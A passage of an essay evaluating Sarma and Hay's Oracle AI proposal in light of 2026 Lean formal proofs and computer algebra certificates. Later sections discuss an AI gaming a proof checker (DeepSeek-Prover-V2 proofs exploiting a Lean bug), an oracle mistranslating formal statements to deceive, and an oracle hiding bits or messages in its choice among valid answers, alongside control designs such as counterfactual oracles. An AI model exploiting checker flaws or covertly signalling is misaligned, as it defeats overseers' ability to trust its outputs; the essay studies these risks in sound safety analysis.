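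Lean cannot always check the multipliers that Macaulay2 finds. In a larger example, Macaulay2 found the multipliers in a few seconds on a desktop computer, but the longest had 16,024 terms. The bridge could transfer them to Lean, but Lean could not prove the equation. The expression was so large that it caused trouble even when Ballard and colleagues told Lean to skip that proof. They are working on a more compact way to represent polynomials.

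Ballard and colleagues also had not found a problem that their bridge could solve and Lean's built-in tool *grind* could not. *Grind* searches for proofs automatically and can do a good deal of algebra without outside help. The bridge itself uses *grind* to check the final equation. Ballard and colleagues also want to store certificates in files, so that one person could do a demanding computation once and others could check the proof without Macaulay2.

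A certificate of this kind shows that an expression is a combination of others. Showing that no combination exists is harder. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4*, do this with SageMath or SymPy. One of their examples is that *x* + *y* is not a combination of *x* + *y*² and *y*². Subtracting the second polynomial from the first gives *x*, so the pair can be replaced by *x* and *y*² without changing the possible combinations. Dividing *x* + *y* by the new pair leaves a nonzero remainder, *y*.

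With several polynomials, though, a nonzero remainder doesn't show that a polynomial isn't a combination of them unless they form a *Gröbner basis*, a set for which every combination leaves remainder zero. Besides the division, Lean therefore has to check that the new pair is a Gröbner basis and generates the same combinations as the old one. Shen and colleagues' software does all this automatically, but only for polynomials with rational coefficients and one way of ordering their terms.

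Mathematicians also use certificates in new research. *A Proof of the Dittert Conjecture in Dimension 4* (2026) relies on a certificate that writes a polynomial in terms of squares, as *x*² − 2*x* + 1 = (*x* − 1)² does on a much smaller scale. The certificate was found without Lean, which then checked that none of the weights on the squares was negative and that the two sides of the equation were equal, and derived the theorem from the certificate.

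An ordinary theorem prover can check a computer algebra system's answer if the answer comes with a usable certificate. Harrison had already shown this in 1994, though Sarma and Hay expected proof checkers for combined systems to require new architectures. The bridge between the systems turns the certificate into a normal proof, which the kernel checks without relying on Maple or Macaulay2. But developers have to arrange this separately for each kind of problem. Where they have no certificate, as when SageMath returns a supposedly complete list of solutions to a differential equation, the answer enters the proof as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without checking whether it is true.

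## Does reliable mathematical software make a question-answering AI safer?

Sarma and Hay expected mathematical software to last as a part of larger AI systems and doubted that language-based question answerers would. By late 2026 there is enough evidence to judge this forecast.

### How the forecast fared

Sarma and Hay were wrong to doubt language processing. The best-known question-answering systems are now general language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which grew out of that field. Most of these models descend from the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in June 2017, two months before Sarma and Hay released their preprint. Sarma and Hay were right that the technology of the original Watson would not last. They also suspected that curated data could replace much of the language processing, but a language model instead gained a curated database as a tool in March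 2023, when Wolfram Research released a plugin that let ChatGPT send questions to Wolfram Alpha.

That is roughly what they meant by a domain-specific oracle, and this part of the forecast was more accurate. OpenAI's *introducing o3 and o4 mini* says the company trained those models to decide when and how to use tools, and such models can use theorem provers. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, completed many complex proof steps by itself but still needed a person to manage the project. Claude soon needed less help. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), it worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

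Sarma and Hay imagined a larger AI passing questions to mathematical software and using the answers. In the recent work, the language model instead finds the mathematics and the theorem prover checks it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026) announced a large set of new results from an internal model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems in the release and put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, or about 156. The others have only a proof in ordinary language. OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers ten earlier research problems, that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

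So theorem provers have become more important, while the role of computer algebra is less clear. A language model can write and run SymPy code, but it can also do much algebra without it. Sarma and Hay's main objection to rebuilding computer algebra inside a prover was the labour involved. That objection has weakened since Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and building a full computer algebra system this way no longer looks infeasible.

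### What the new proofs establish

The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, is about how sharply waves can focus. It implies that extreme focusing must be brief, so at a typical moment the waves are far less concentrated than in the worst case. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026 and formalized the proof in Lean the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem about how little room is needed to turn a needle.

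Because Lean has checked the proof, anyone who accepts the formal statement can rely on the result without following the argument, but understanding the argument still takes separate work. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls the manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version of another theorem that OpenAI's models settled. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that the models' proof is correct because there is a Lean version, but expects to need some time to digest it.

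The practical consequences of a checked proof can also be unclear. On 16 October OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which hundreds of papers had used to argue that certain computing problems are hard. 张 (2026) reports in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* that much more research is needed to find out how much faster programs for those problems can become.

Software proofs work differently, because they concern a particular program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software for crashes by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of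 Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, notes that the proofs apply to the compiled code that the computer runs. A compiler error therefore can't undermine them.

A proof can cover far more inputs than testing can. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible 100-byte inputs, too many to test. One of Anthropic's proofs can show that a test program built from the library for one type of chip will never crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover longer inputs, other chips, or programs that use the library differently. It also does not show that the library gives the right answers, so a version of Maple with no memory errors could still return the wrong integral.

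### Would a larger system exploit a flaw?

Sarma and Hay worried that a powerful AI might exploit weaknesses in its mathematical component. There is reason to worry less about this with theorem provers. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because it is virtually impossible to get a false proof past a small, verified checker.

This is persuasive if the nonsense is unrelated to the checker's flaws, but training can link the two. Suppose developers reward a model whenever the software accepts its proof. On a problem the model can't solve, only attempts that pass because of a flaw earn a reward, so training makes such attempts more common, even if the model has no intent to deceive. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in the extended version of *AGI Safety Literature Review*, mention a similar, older case in which a boat-racing program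 went in circles and crashed into obstacles because its reward was slightly wrong.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, by rewarding it for proofs that Lean accepted. In 2025, a small version of the model seemed to solve several university competition problems that the large version could not. Lean users found that these proofs relied on a bug in an old version of the software around Lean's kernel. The bug hid a missing step in the proofs. Later versions of Lean do not have it.

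Kernels have bugs too. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Sozeau and colleagues reported that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq. They responded by writing a new checker for a large part of Coq's logic and proving it correct in Coq itself, although they had to assume some properties of that logic. As simpler precautions, users can recheck a finished proof with an independent kernel, have the software list every axiom the proof relies on, and fix the formal statement before the model starts so that the model can't change it.

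DeepSeek's model is good evidence for part of Sarma and Hay's premise, that a system under enough pressure to get answers accepted will find flaws its developers missed. It is weak evidence for the rest, that a system would plan to mislead a user through a series of subtly wrong calculations, because the model only got credit for proofs it didn't have.

### What a proof leaves out

Scientific American wrote in September 2026 that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the correctness of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Most of the remaining doubt about any such proof is whether the formal statement means what people think it means.

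Fermat's Last Theorem shows how easily this could happen. It states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. If somebody wrote the theorem in Lean and forgot the word "positive", the Lean statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean would correctly accept a one-line disproof. Few people would be fooled, since the statement fits on one line even though the proof takes 13 million. Research problems often depend on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change the meaning. When Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's release, four days after it appeared, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

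The best reply is that checking a statement is far less work than checking a proof. Kleppmann expects the hard part to become specifying the right properties, which still takes expertise but is much quicker than writing the proofs by hand. That is reassuring as long as people write the statements or at least read them carefully. An untrustworthy AI that translated the user's question into Lean by itself could deceive the user by mistranslating it.

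Even a true answer to the right question can be manipulative. Suppose an engineer asks an oracle for a bridge design that meets formal safety requirements, and 1,024 designs meet them. The oracle can prove that its design meets the requirements, but it still chooses which design to offer. That choice can carry ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the oracle could use it to favour a particular supplier or pass a message to another system. The proof can carry much more information in this way than the choice of design.

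Reliable proof checking does help with that last problem. A user could ask a yes-or-no question, have the kernel check the oracle's proof, and see only the verdict, so no persuasive text in the proof would reach them. The oracle could still prove the statement, disprove it or fail to do either, but a choice among three outcomes carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. It could withhold a proof, but it couldn't give a false answer. This may be the best reason to connect theorem provers with Oracle AI. Sarma and Hay list yes-or-no answers among the proposed restrictions and proof checkers among their projects, but they don't combine them.

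The method only works for questions that somebody can state formally, such as whether a program ever reads outside its own memory. Whether a government should approve a new drug is not such a question, because a proof might settle some of the statistics but not how to weigh the side effects against the benefits. A theorem prover also can't check the promises that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom feared an oracle would make, and an oracle that could win people over in conversation would have little need to give them false mathematical answers.

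Sarma and Hay partly answer this. They call robust components "an important counterpart to general control strategies", so they mean them to be used alongside other restrictions and can't fairly be accused of claiming too much. But this doesn't show that the components contribute much, and they are likely to contribute less the more an oracle can do through ordinary language.

Better mathematical software can make AI more capable as well as more reliable, and Sarma and Hay don't weigh this risk. A proof checker gives developers an almost unlimited supply of accurate feedback for training, as DeepSeek's project illustrates. If mathematicians and engineers would improve the software anyway, safety researchers who join in will hardly speed up AI, but they will hardly speed up the safety benefits either. Safety researchers have a stronger case for work that others neglect or that mainly helps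 defenders. Anthropic justifies its software proofs this way, arguing that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in ordinary programs.

### Changing the oracle's incentives, or proving more

Stuart Armstrong addressed manipulation more directly in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which Sarma and Hay cite. One of his two designs is the counterfactual oracle. Suppose people ask it for next month's wheat price. In one case out of a hundred, chosen at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone until the month is over and then scores it against the real price. In the other 99 cases, people read the answer, but the oracle gets no score for it. The oracle can earn a reward only for answers nobody has read, so it gains nothing by influencing readers.

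The oracle in this design predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction, which may be the wrong thing to know if many people will act on it. The question also needs an answer that a machine can score later. Armstrong's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of possible answers, which leaves it little room for manipulation but requires people to think of the right answer first. Both designs deal with the oracle's reasons for misleading people, whereas Sarma and Hay deal with one of its opportunities to do so. The two approaches fit together quite well in mathematics, where a theorem prover could do the scoring.

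*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, extends the idea of proof from an AI's answers to its behaviour. It calls for a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI will meet the specification if the model is right. For a system that controls a power grid, the specification might rule out blackouts, and the model would have to describe the grid, the weather and the customers. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its director.

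This would cover many of the dangers that mathematical oracles leave untouched, but it needs much more than a sound kernel. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof can only be about a model, so at best it guarantees a rough approximation of what an AI will do in the physical world over short periods. A theorem about whole numbers doesn't have this problem, and the proofs of the 123 libraries have it only mildly, because engineers can describe a computer chip very precisely. Nobody can describe a society or a human body nearly that precisely, and a superintelligent system might be especially good at finding where the model is wrong.

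### How other researchers received the paper

The extended version of Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* covers Sarma and Hay's proposal in one sentence, in a passage on oracles and confinement. That sentence describes computer algebra systems as concrete examples of oracles that deserve further study, and doesn't mention theorem provers. The review also mistakenly cites the paper for the idea that human values build on those of other mammals, which comes from Sarma and Hay's other article in the same journal issue. The shorter 2018 conference version leaves out the passage on oracles.

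The paper doesn't deserve credit for the formal proofs of 2026 just because it preceded them. The Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem well before Sarma and Hay wrote, about a decade after Andrew Wiles first proved the theorem in 1995. Anthropic traces its own proof to that proposal and to the project that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started in 2024.
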